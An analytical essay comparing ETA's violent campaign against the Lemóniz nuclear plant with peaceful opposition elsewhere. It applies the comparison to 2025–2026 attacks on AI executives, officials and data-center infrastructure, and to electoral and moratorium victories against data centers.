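The conservative Basque Nationalist Party, which ran the regional government, still wanted the plant, as did the Spanish center and right. The radical Basque nationalist parties opposed it, and the Socialists were divided. In December 1981, after a year with more than 200 ETA attacks on Iberduero, the Basque Parliament voted 28 to 11 to accept a report that found the construction met legal requirements. In March 1982 the Basque government, the Spanish government and Iberduero agreed to start the plant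 in June 1983, and the workers returned. A new Basque public company would run it. On May 5, the day that company was formally created, ETA murdered the project director, Ángel Pascual. Work stopped again and never resumed.

In 1984 Spain's Socialist government declared a nuclear moratorium that halted five unfinished reactors, including both at Lemóniz. A later government canceled all five in 1994. Electricity customers covered the companies' losses through their bills until 2015. They paid more than €5.7 billion in total, according to Fundación Renovables' *The Future of Nuclear Energy in Spain* (2025), which cites the Spanish regulator.

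*Controversia nuclear en España* (Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara, 2021) counts more than 300 attacks on the plant's installations and mentions three ETA members who died while trying to plant explosives at electrical sites. Including them, the five people ETA murdered, the man shot at the fence and the woman shot at Tudela, at least ten people died in about five years. This was a campaign of sabotage, with far too few deaths to count as a war.

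### Why people died over one plant and not the other

Austria held a referendum, had no armed group of its own to take up the cause, and had been a democracy for decades. Spain refused a referendum, had the armed group ETA, and was just coming out of a dictatorship. Because the two cases differ in all three ways, comparing only Zwentendorf with Lemóniz can't show which difference mattered. Other Spanish nuclear projects help to separate their effects.

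The Basques had good reason to feel ignored. In March 1980, 233 elected officials from 101 Basque municipalities demanded a halt, and in June the Basque Parliament approved a referendum, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia. In September the town council of Munguía refused the plant a license, but construction went on. Adolfo Suárez's government in Madrid replied that energy policy was a national matter and that the Basques could not vote on it. Juanes's newspaper report *El PNV propone iniciar un INI vasco con Lemóniz* described the referendum as the main disagreement between the Basque and Spanish governments, since both wanted the plant finished.

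Yet ETA planted its first bomb three years before the Basque Parliament asked for a referendum, and it murdered Pascual after that same elected parliament had cleared the plant. A group willing to defy a parliament would probably have defied a referendum it lost. A vote might have had more effect on the ordinary marchers, some of whom would have found it harder to cheer for the bombers after losing. If the marchers had won, ETA would have had no plant to bomb. But Spain also refused referendums elsewhere, and in Deba people stopped a plant without a vote or a bomb, even under a dictator.

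The existence of ETA explains the killings much better than the lack of a referendum does. In Galicia, which also has its own language and nationalists, a utility planned a reactor at Xove. Galician nationalists joined the protests and used them to win support in the countryside, much as Basque nationalists did. Galicia had no referendum either, and the company never built the plant. López Romo and Lanero Táboas see the Basque movement's tolerance of terrorism as one of the main differences between the two cases.

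ETA had other targets besides nuclear power. In the late 1970s, one branch of ETA sent a threatening letter to the owner of a polluting farm. ETA later campaigned against a motorway, and the planners changed its route. It also campaigned against a high-speed railway, and killed a businessman over it in 2008. Javier Olaberri, a nuclear engineer who led the opposition to Lemóniz in the Basque Parliament, was furious about Ryan's murder. He said that opponents of nuclear power had never been in a worse position to defend their ideas, and accused ETA of using a popular cause as cover.

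Still, ETA had some support within the anti-nuclear movement. Some marchers chanted for ETA to use Goma-2, a brand of explosive, on the plant. The anti-nuclear organizations argued about the attacks among themselves but never publicly condemned them, and some activists said that mass protest and armed struggle complemented each other. If WISE is right about the dynamite, a few of the plant's workers also helped ETA.

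Harsh policing is the weakest of the three explanations for how the violence began. The authorities banned some local meetings, arrested 40 people at a demonstration in Mungia in February 1978, and a month later watched a march from helicopters and from jeeps with machine guns. But they had also authorized the first large march, in August 1976, when May Day marches were still illegal, and the shooting at Tudela came two years after the first bomb. The dictatorship probably did more damage by approving the plants without any public debate, whereas the Austrian government argued for its plant in public and lost the vote. Many Basques came to see Lemóniz as something Madrid had forced on them, which was also ETA's complaint about Spanish rule in general.

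This suggests that an existing armed movement taking up opposition to AI would be a more worrying sign than anger at the technology. Such a movement can already sustain a campaign of sabotage, unlike someone who has just begun to worry about superintelligence.

### What ended Lemóniz

The Auñamendi Encyclopedia says violence achieved what popular pressure could not. But the economic historians de la Torre and Rubio-Varas conclude in *¿España nuclearizada?* that the moratorium was mainly a rescue of power companies on the brink of bankruptcy. By their account, the companies had borrowed heavily, much of it in foreign currency. Then interest rates and the dollar rose, and new safety rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States delayed construction. By 1984, interest and debt repayments took 75% of what the electricity industry billed. Demand had also fallen well short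 of forecasts, which had assumed that the growth of the 1960s would continue.

The government gave low demand as its main reason for the moratorium. Felipe González, the prime minister who imposed it, said two decades later that he had been worried about safety and nuclear waste. Politicians tend to remember their motives as better than they were, so the figures on debt are stronger evidence of why the moratorium was imposed.

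Debt and low demand explain why Spain cut its whole program. The moratorium also stopped two reactors at Valdecaballeros and one at Trillo, and ETA had not killed anyone to stop those. But debt and low demand don't explain why Lemóniz was still unfinished in 1984, since the March 1982 agreement scheduled it to start in June 1983. The agreement required an audit and an emergency plan, so inspectors could have caused further delays, but the plant was nearly complete and both governments wanted it to run.

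Violence also added to the costs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*, published in the month of Pascual's murder, reported that Iberduero had already spent $2 billion on the plant and claimed to have lost over $400 million in the previous year. Repairs to bombed power equipment had cost another $30 million. By then, according to Juanes, the company was ready to give up the plant.

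The government let two other unfinished reactors, Trillo I and Vandellós II, go ahead. Rey Cases says in *Spain's Nuclear History* that the government considered local acceptance when choosing which reactors to keep. If so, peaceful opposition counted too, although his article is a pro-nuclear opinion piece that gets the type of reactor at Lemóniz wrong.

At least one of the reactors at Lemóniz would probably have run if ETA had not attacked the project. Even with the attacks, a government might have finished the plant under armed guard if the industry had not faced debt and weak demand. ETA caused a delay that became permanent because of the industry's finances. But Fernández and colleagues find no consensus among historians on how much ETA mattered, and López Romo and Lanero Táboas decline to credit the closure to anyone. ETA was attacking a company that was losing money on a product it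 could not sell enough of. A company with rising sales and investors eager to lend would have had much stronger reasons to keep building.

### Technologies held back without fighting

Killings like those at Lemóniz are unusual, even in cases where people have stopped a technology. From 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Activists tore up some test fields, but the countries that wanted to sell the crops, led by the United States, complained to the World Trade Organization. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries banned cloning to produce a human baby, and nobody is known to have done it. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France still built Concorde, but only their own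 national airlines bought it.

Researchers have begun to collect such cases with AI in mind. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, points to a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought they were inevitable. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis.

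The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen mainly on others. Supersonic flight fits fairly well, since the passengers save time and the people below hear the boom. Zwentendorf fits less well, because Austrians were worried about an accident in their own country.

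Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because both select for successes and leave out technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Some entries may not be examples of restraint. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation than deliberate restraint for why electric cars lost out to petrol cars early in the 20th century. Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have failed even if it had been silent.

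Even if every case on the lists were genuine, many people would object that none of these technologies offered as much military or economic advantage as AI. A country without genetically modified maize pays a little more for animal feed, while one without advanced AI might fall behind its rivals in every industry and lose the next war. If so, governments would be much less willing to give up AI and much more willing to fight over it.

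One reply is that technologies nobody built always look less valuable in hindsight. Spanish planners in the 1970s expected nuclear power to free the country from imported oil. Their 1975 plan called for it to produce 56% of Spain's electricity by 1985, and Iberduero's supporters said the Basque economy could not do without Lemóniz. Austria and Spain both managed without the plants they gave up. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Spain* reports that the conservative government elected in 2011 lifted the moratorium. But Spain still relies on reactors that average about 40 years old.

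Another reply is that AI Impacts looks for people who gave up a benefit to spare others, which is hard to do, whereas builders who thought superintelligence would kill them too would need only self-interest to give it up. But many builders don't believe in the danger, or think they can manage it better than their competitors.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built up a huge program. The cheating did not lead to a war, but it is a discouraging precedent for a treaty on AI. States have sometimes used force to keep others from getting weapons that promised a more decisive advantage than biological weapons did, as when they bombed foreign nuclear programs.

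These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it, because in most of the cases no rival gains from the restraint. Austria gave up nuclear power while West Germany kept building reactors, and this did not make Austria more vulnerable to invasion. A local moratorium on data centers is similar, since a town that refuses a data center loses tax revenue but nothing more serious. But a national government that unilaterally stops building advanced AI has to consider what its rivals will do with theirs, a commitment problem that did not arise at Zwentendorf or Lemóniz.

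## Attacks on AI executives, local officials and AI sites since 2025

Opponents of AI have no equivalent of the armed movement behind the Lemóniz bombings, which had existed for years before it took up the nuclear issue. But since November 2025, people acting alone or in small groups have threatened AI staff, shot at a city councilman's front door, thrown a firebomb at an executive's home, and smashed windows and cameras in the United States and Canada. None of these attacks killed anyone. The motive in several cases is still unknown, and some of those may have had nothing to do with AI.

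### A threat and two attacks on homes

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a threat. The company feared a co-founder of Stop AI, a small protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and had blocked OpenAI's doors. The group said that he had assaulted another member in a dispute over money, and that his behavior made other members fear he would get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Stop AI warned the police and the companies, and no attack followed.

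The first shooting came five months later in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 times at the front door of city council member Ron Gibson's home shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), a city commission had rezoned land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data center. Gibson had publicly supported the project, while residents had objected to its pollution and its water and electricity use. The police called the shooting a targeted attack and the FBI joined the investigation, but no one had been arrested by late October.

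The note makes the grievance clear, but it does not show that the shooter cared about AI. Someone furious about a large building in the neighborhood that uses a lot of water might have been just as furious about a bottling plant.

Four days later, at about 4 a.m. on April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. Prosecutors say he struck the glass doors with a chair and told the guards that he would burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

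He was also carrying a document titled *Your Last Warning*, which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. According to court filings quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, the document warns of "our impending extinction" and says that since the writer is urging others to kill, "I must lead by example". If prosecutors are right that Moreno-Gama wrote it, his motive is better documented than that of any other attacker in this period.

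Federal prosecutors charged him with trying to destroy property with an explosive, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered destructive device, which carries up to 10. California prosecutors filed about a dozen charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard at the house. The possible penalty on the state charges is 19 years to life, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*. The local US attorney called the attack domestic terrorism, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported, but neither federal charge is for terrorism.

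Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exaggerating it to please a billionaire. The San Francisco district attorney replied that she would have brought the same case for any resident.

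*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covers a July hearing where the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for a program that offers treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defense was not yet asking for the program. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. Exame reported in October that he had also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges. The accusations remain unproven, and no jury has yet weighed the document found on him.

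Police have also looked for an accomplice. According to records described in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), an unidentified young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The records also make it unlikely that the Indianapolis shooting inspired his attack four days later. He first checked in on April 6, the day of the shooting, so he had probably planned his journey from Texas before he could have heard about it.

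Early on April 12, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. Police found several guns and arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. Few people outside the neighborhood would have heard of the shot if not for the firebomb two days before. Police did not announce a motive, so the shooting does not belong in a count of attacks on AI unless new evidence turns up.

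Threats are harder to count than attacks. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), describes a man who followed an employee with a badge into the lobby of the AI company Anthropic on April 15. He showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed" and he needed to warn someone. He left without violence, and police did not arrest him. That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of its employees. San Francisco police have answered several calls about threats to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

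The Journal reports that such threats are rising. That is plausible, but companies also report more threats and journalists look harder for them in the weeks after someone firebombs a chief executive's house.

### Attacks on property

On June 21, an explosion and fire damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies data centers. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000. Authorities say Xander McLendon, 23, broke in and was trying to place an explosive device when it went off. He suffered severe burns and called emergency services. A grand jury indicted him in October on charges that include arson and burglary, and he is in jail on a $1 million bond. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, his trial will start on March 10, 2027.

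Neither police nor prosecutors have announced a motive for the attack on the power company's substation. Local headlines mention data centers because the substation powers them, but Americans have attacked substations for many reasons, including burglary and white supremacist plots to cause blackouts. If the trial shows that the defendant wanted to cut off the data centers, this would be the most serious attempt so far to damage AI infrastructure in the United States.

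It was clearer what the vandals in Montreal opposed. At about 11:45 p.m. on September 15, police on patrol found broken windows and graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one of the slogans was "burn the data centers" and that vandals also hit the nearby building of an unnamed AI company. Police believe that about ten people took part. They arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene but later released her without conditions. The attack came hours before a large AI conference that Mila helped organize (The Canadian Press, *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested*, 2026).

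"Ransack" is too strong a word, since the police described smashed windows and spray paint and did not say that anyone had searched or looted the offices. Wilkins also treats the vandalism as representative of popular feeling about AI, but the actions of ten people at midnight are weak evidence of that. Fear of superintelligence is an unlikely motive, because Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The vandals either did not know about his warnings or did not care. Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* mentions that he was due to speak at the conference that week.

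Another Montreal case shows that this kind of anger can reach businesses that have little to do with AI. Global News' *Montreal self-serve bakery vandalized again as anti-tech message left* reports that someone smashed the windows of a shop belonging to a small bakery chain. The words "Action anti tech" were on the wall. Less than three months earlier, masked people had taken bread from the same shop, and an anonymous group had said it was protesting against facial recognition there. The owners deny using facial recognition. The shop does have self-service shelves, but the owner says nobody lost a job because of them.

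The most common targets have been Flock Safety's cameras, which use AI to read license plates and help police track cars. Exame reports that people had destroyed more than 240 of them across the United States by early September 2026. In the second half of 1830, English rioters attacked about twice as many threshing machines, in a country with about a twentieth as many people as the United States has today. The cameras also have little to do with building more powerful AI. People who break them are objecting to surveillance, and they might object nearly as much to an ordinary video camera monitored by a police officer.

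### How CSIS judged the record

McCabe (2026) assessed these incidents in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, published on October 22 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The analysis defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. According to Exame's summary, two incidents meet this definition: the shooting at Gibson's home and the attack on Altman's. CSIS found no link between the attackers, no organization directing them, and no sign of a looser campaign in which separate attackers inspire one another.

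Both classifications depend on an intent to kill that nobody has proved. The Indianapolis shooter is unknown. Firing 13 bullets through the door of a sleeping family's home could easily have killed someone, but the shooter may have wanted only to terrify them. In San Francisco, the defense says that burning a gate is a crime against property. If a jury agreed, the CSIS count might drop to one. The definition also leaves out sabotage that is not meant to kill. The machine-breakers of 1811 mostly committed this kind of sabotage, and a campaign against data centers would probably start with it. On the four-level scale, the two April attacks are isolated attacks. The destruction of cameras is widespread enough to be a campaign, but it lacks the organized group that a campaign requires.

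CSIS lists several developments that would change its assessment. One is new attackers copying the methods and targets of earlier ones. Another is organization, such as signs of coordination, or open support for violence from extremist communities or groups formed to carry out attacks. CSIS also warns about the spread of the belief that protests and elections cannot stop AI.

Its example of the last of these is South Africa. In 1960, police shot dead dozens of people protesting against apartheid at Sharpeville, and the government banned the African National Congress, the main legal organization for black South Africans. Some of its members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and in 1961 they formed an armed wing that sabotaged government buildings and infrastructure. The comparison is a useful warning about what happens when a government closes off peaceful opposition,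 but the situation in the United States is very different. Black South Africans had no vote in national elections, while Americans who dislike data centers can vote out their local councilmen. In 2026, many were trying to do so.

Open political channels do not restrain everyone, as ETA's campaign showed. They matter most to people who have not yet decided to use violence.

CSIS also points to small-group dynamics, in which some people commit extreme acts to win approval from a radical community, including an online one. Someone who attacks alone can therefore still be seeking a group's approval. There is a hint of this in the April document, whose author presented the firebombing as proof of his sincerity. The Journal has also reported that Moreno-Gama called in online messages for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with shooting dead the head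 of a health insurance company in New York in December 2024. If prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama, he was copying someone from outside the dispute over AI.

Opponents of AI are also angry for different reasons, including military uses, surveillance, lost jobs, the water and power that data centers consume, and the risk of human extinction. CSIS thinks this variety makes the threat harder to judge, because no single cause unites the possible attackers. It probably also makes a large campaign harder to organize. Someone who shoots at a councilman over a rezoning vote would be satisfied if the data center were built elsewhere, and has no obvious reason to join forces with someone who thinks superintelligence will end the world.

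An established extremist movement could still take up opposition to AI. Members of white supremacist groups in Michigan and Texas have put up banners and stickers that mix opposition to data centers with hatred of Jews. This is the closest parallel so far to ETA's adoption of the anti-nuclear cause, but these groups have not used explosives as ETA did at Lemóniz. CSIS found no evidence that they are planning a terrorist campaign against the industry.

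### Earlier violence against technology

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, is still the main influence on people who want to stop modern technology by force. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. He persuaded the Washington Post to print his manifesto by promising to stop the bombings if it did. He argued in the manifesto that modern technology is a single system that takes away people's freedom and can't be reformed, since nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad ones. He concluded that people had to destroy all of it. His brother recognized the ideas and the writing and went to the FBI.

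In his 2025 book *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano, a political scientist at the University of Bath, traces what came after Kaczynski. He uses "anti-technology extremism" only for the view that violence is justified to stop or destroy modern technology. He finds it in circles that otherwise have little in common: anarchists who see technology as a tool of the state, eco-extremists who want to defend wild nature against civilization, and ecofascists who combine environmentalism with racism. Kaczynski appeals to all of them because he blamed the system itself and wrote little about who should run things afterwards. In 2011, a Mexican group that admired him sent a parcel bomb to a university near Mexico City and injured two professors. The group was worried about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale.

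Fear of superintelligence fits this tradition only in part. Kaczynski would not have accepted any treaty, because he also wanted to get rid of electricity grids and factories. Someone who fears only superintelligence may like every other technology and would have no reason left to attack if governments halted the development of superintelligence, so a political settlement with them is possible. The Montreal graffiti and the bakery windows look closer to the older tradition, although a few slogans are weak evidence.

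Kaczynski also shows that one patient person can keep up a bombing campaign for 17 years, which otherwise takes an organization. But his bombs did not start a movement large enough to slow any technology, and he was caught because a relative turned him in.

### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

After the firebombing, Altman published a photograph of his family and wrote that fear of AI was justified but people needed to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Others go further and blame people who say AI will kill everyone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has long argued that such talk radicalizes some people who hear it.

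Anyone who believes that a few companies are about to kill his family, and that nobody will stop them, can justify almost any act that might prevent it. De Garis attributes the same logic to his Terrans. The April document also goes directly from impending extinction to a list of people to kill. FOX 11 Los Angeles reports that Moreno-Gama had been active two years earlier on an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI.

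PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. He had discussed these ideas on the forum, but two years is a long gap, and FOX 11 Los Angeles notes that nobody knows what turned him from talking to violence. The psychosis his lawyer describes would complicate the matter further, because a person in that state may fasten on whatever frightening idea is in the news. Even if he was ill, the idea may still have influenced whose house he went to. The FBI called the attack planned, and he had been in the city for four days.

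The other incidents give little support to the accusation that extinction warnings cause violence. The note in Indianapolis was about data centers, the attacks on traffic cameras were about surveillance, and the Montreal vandals attacked the institute of a man who himself warns of extinction. If such warnings were the main cause of violence, more of it should have been aimed at the companies building the most advanced AI, and less at councilmen and traffic cameras. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and one of them is accused of carrying out a firebombing in response. The warnings may direct a rare violent person toward AI executives without making many people violent.

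A single case can't settle this either way. A fair test would compare how many people support or commit violence among those who believe in the danger and among similar people who do not. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the events that make them believable.

Critics of the industry answer that its own leaders have spread the fear. Altman signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Americans are angry about the future the companies describe, with its lost jobs and possible catastrophe, and that better wording won't help. The essay imagines a construction worker asking why the companies keep building AI if they expect this future.

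A related complaint is that companies present this future as inevitable. Someone who accepts that AI will take his job, and that no law or vote can prevent it, holds a belief that CSIS counts as a warning sign. Executives therefore have good reason to stop calling this future inevitable, but their doing so only weakly explains the attacks. The essay is about hostility, which is common, whereas violence is rare. Whoever shot at Gibson's door was also reacting to a decision that elected officials could still have reversed.

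Companies that face regulation benefit if the public sees their critics as dangerous, and campaigners benefit if the companies get the blame. Neither side can reasonably ask the other to be silent. If superintelligence could cause extinction, people need to hear about it, and if it could not, the remedy is to show why. But speakers can control what they tell a frightened listener to do next. A listener who hears that the danger is grave but that a treaty could remove it has a reason to write to a senator, and he has no reason to refrain from violence if he is told instead that death is certain and politics is hopeless.

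### Why the attacks have stayed small

The Luddites and ETA both benefited from the silence of people who shared their cause, but Stop AI reported one of its own founders to the police before he had attacked anybody from an AI company. A sabotage campaign needs people who will hide the saboteurs, and the best-known groups that oppose superintelligence have done the opposite. Their motive is practical as well as moral, since a single murder would discredit them more than any lobbyist could.

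The groups have less influence over people who have never joined them. The Indianapolis shooter was still at large more than six months later, and so were most of the Montreal vandals. Their attacks might be easier to imitate than the one on Altman's home, which ended in an arrest within hours. By late October, however, CSIS had found no third attack that met its definition. Six months is a short time, and Kaczynski sometimes waited years between bombs, but a wave of imitators would probably have appeared by then.

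Local officials are more exposed than executives. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that officials in several communities have received threats as opposition to data centers grows. An AI company can respond to a threat by hiring guards. A part-time councilman has no such protection for himself or his family, and is about as exposed as the farmers of 1830 were. Intimidation is therefore more likely to work on local officials than on AI companies. But a council that gives in stops only one data center, and the company can look for land in the next county.

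## Elections, moratoriums and the policing of opponents in 2026

Critics of the AI industry often warn that people will turn to violence if governments ignore them. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, sets out this argument using a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence. On this account, AI creates grievances about work, the power of institutions and personal life. The grievances are more dangerous because it is hard to say who is responsible when AI does harm, and because the technology changes faster than any law that might remedy the harm. Abrams thinks governments can lower the risk by responding to public concerns, for instance with moratoriums on data centers.

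If that is right, the risk depends partly on how much opponents can win through legal means. In the United States in 2026, people trying to keep a data center out of their town won very often, while those trying to stop superintelligence won almost nothing.

### Projects blocked and delayed

The most widely quoted figures on local opposition to data centers in the United States come from Data Center Watch, which has tracked it since 2023. The project uses only public material, such as media reports, legal filings and social media, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security company that offers risk analysis to AI companies, but Miquel Vila, who wrote Data Center Watch's 2025 report, says no client pays for the project. Later counts appear in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's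 *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The average value of projects on the list fell from almost $6 billion in spring 2025 to about $1.5 billion a year later. Either opposition has spread to smaller projects, or reporters now cover fights they used to miss. Vila also points out that developers were proposing far more data centers, which gave more communities something to oppose.

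The totals overstate what opponents have stopped. More than half of the projects on the spring 2025 list were only delayed and may still open. Some would have been late anyway. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that power constraints and shortages of grid equipment are also holding up construction. Others may never have been realistic. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said speculators were pushing dozens of projects in his state without the money, electricity or customers to build them, according to *Governors' races including Wisconsin are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (WXPR, 2026).

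But the totals also leave out data centers that developers never proposed because a county had already blocked them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several such counties and towns. Independence County in Arkansas adopted a moratorium through 2031 although it had received no specific proposal, and Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused new construction for 18 months. New York's governor launched the first statewide moratorium, on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide ban.

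Developers are fighting some of these decisions in court, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that they have begun to win. In Archbald, a small Pennsylvania borough where developers want to build about 50 server warehouses, one developer has sued and another is trying to force six of the seven council members to withdraw from the decision. Companies have every right to sue, but residents who won a vote and then lost in court might conclude that voting was pointless, as many Basques did when the Spanish government refused them a referendum on Lemóniz.

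### The November elections

On November 3, dozens of towns voted on data centers. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report, cites the polling firm Redbud Consulting's count of 47 local referendums. Restrictions won 44 of the 45 with complete results. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives a lower count of 41 measures and reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people.

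None of these votes was close, unlike Austria's nuclear referendum. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, reports an average margin of 49 percentage points and notes that both conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal Alhambra, California, voted for bans. The measures varied widely in strength, and some only advised officials to act. One of the strictest, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is a Kansas community's ten-year ban on the most water-intensive data centers, which can be lifted only by another public vote.

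More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also repeats a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but even a much smaller gap would be evidence that the better-funded side doesn't always win.

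The effect of data centers on the bigger races was less clear. Democrats took control of Congress and won governorships in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, often after promising to be tough on data centers. Data Center Watch told AP that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor favored tighter rules, and 12 favored bans or moratoriums. In a widely quoted NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called data centers crucial, far fewer than called corruption or the cost of living crucial. AP concluded that the issue was not especially motivating.

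These two accounts probably rest on much the same answers. Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* says that one firm, SSRS, conducts the poll for AP, NBC and several other broadcasters. In the NBC results, which Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters answered "crucial" about data centers and another 33% answered "major". Voters could give those answers for as many issues as they liked, so the 56% does not mean that data centers decided most people's votes.

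*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports survey research finding that Americans who opposed data centers were more likely to back Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the backlash helped Democrats, but people who had turned against President Trump may also have turned against an industry he champions.

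Winning an election does not by itself stop construction. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, announced before the vote that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic system. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. Once she has tried to pass one, it will be easier to judge how able opponents are to stop construction lawfully.

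The losers have so far reacted as they would to any election defeat, whereas the Cosmists in de Garis's story buy weapons at this point. An official of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told AP that he expected the winners to want to keep their promises, and warned of lost tax revenue. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

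### Protests in Europe

European opponents had won fewer victories by November. On November 6, about a hundred protesters entered the construction site of a Microsoft data center in Amsterdam, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that hundreds of protesters clashed with police nearby and that police detained one person. The next day, about 2,000 people marched in Dublin and about 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, with no violence reported at either.

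A coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres had planned actions at 85 locations. It wants an immediate moratorium on large data centers in Europe until governments write clearer rules, but says it does not want to close existing ones. Microsoft said it respected peaceful expression but did not condone unlawful action, while the site's owner asked the protesters to leave safely and talk. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, did not offer a moratorium. She said Europe needed its own AI capacity, but citizens also had to be able to trust that data centers would not sharply raise their energy bills or cause blackouts.

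National governments have gone a little further. Denmark has restricted new grid connections for data centers, and Finland's government is preparing restrictions after a Google subsidiary allegedly cleared forest without a permit. An organized coalition with a negotiable demand and some early concessions has good reasons to keep its marches peaceful. There was one arrest in two days of protests across 16 countries, which suggests that the marches were mostly peaceful.

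### Stopping a building and stopping AI

Researchers asked Americans in August to explain their opposition in their own words, and reported in Talking Points Memo that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. A town can satisfy most of these people by refusing a permit, or by making the developer pay for its own power lines and use less water.

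Attitudes to AI do play some part in how voters see local data centers, which may be the only thing related to AI that many of them ever get to vote on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them.

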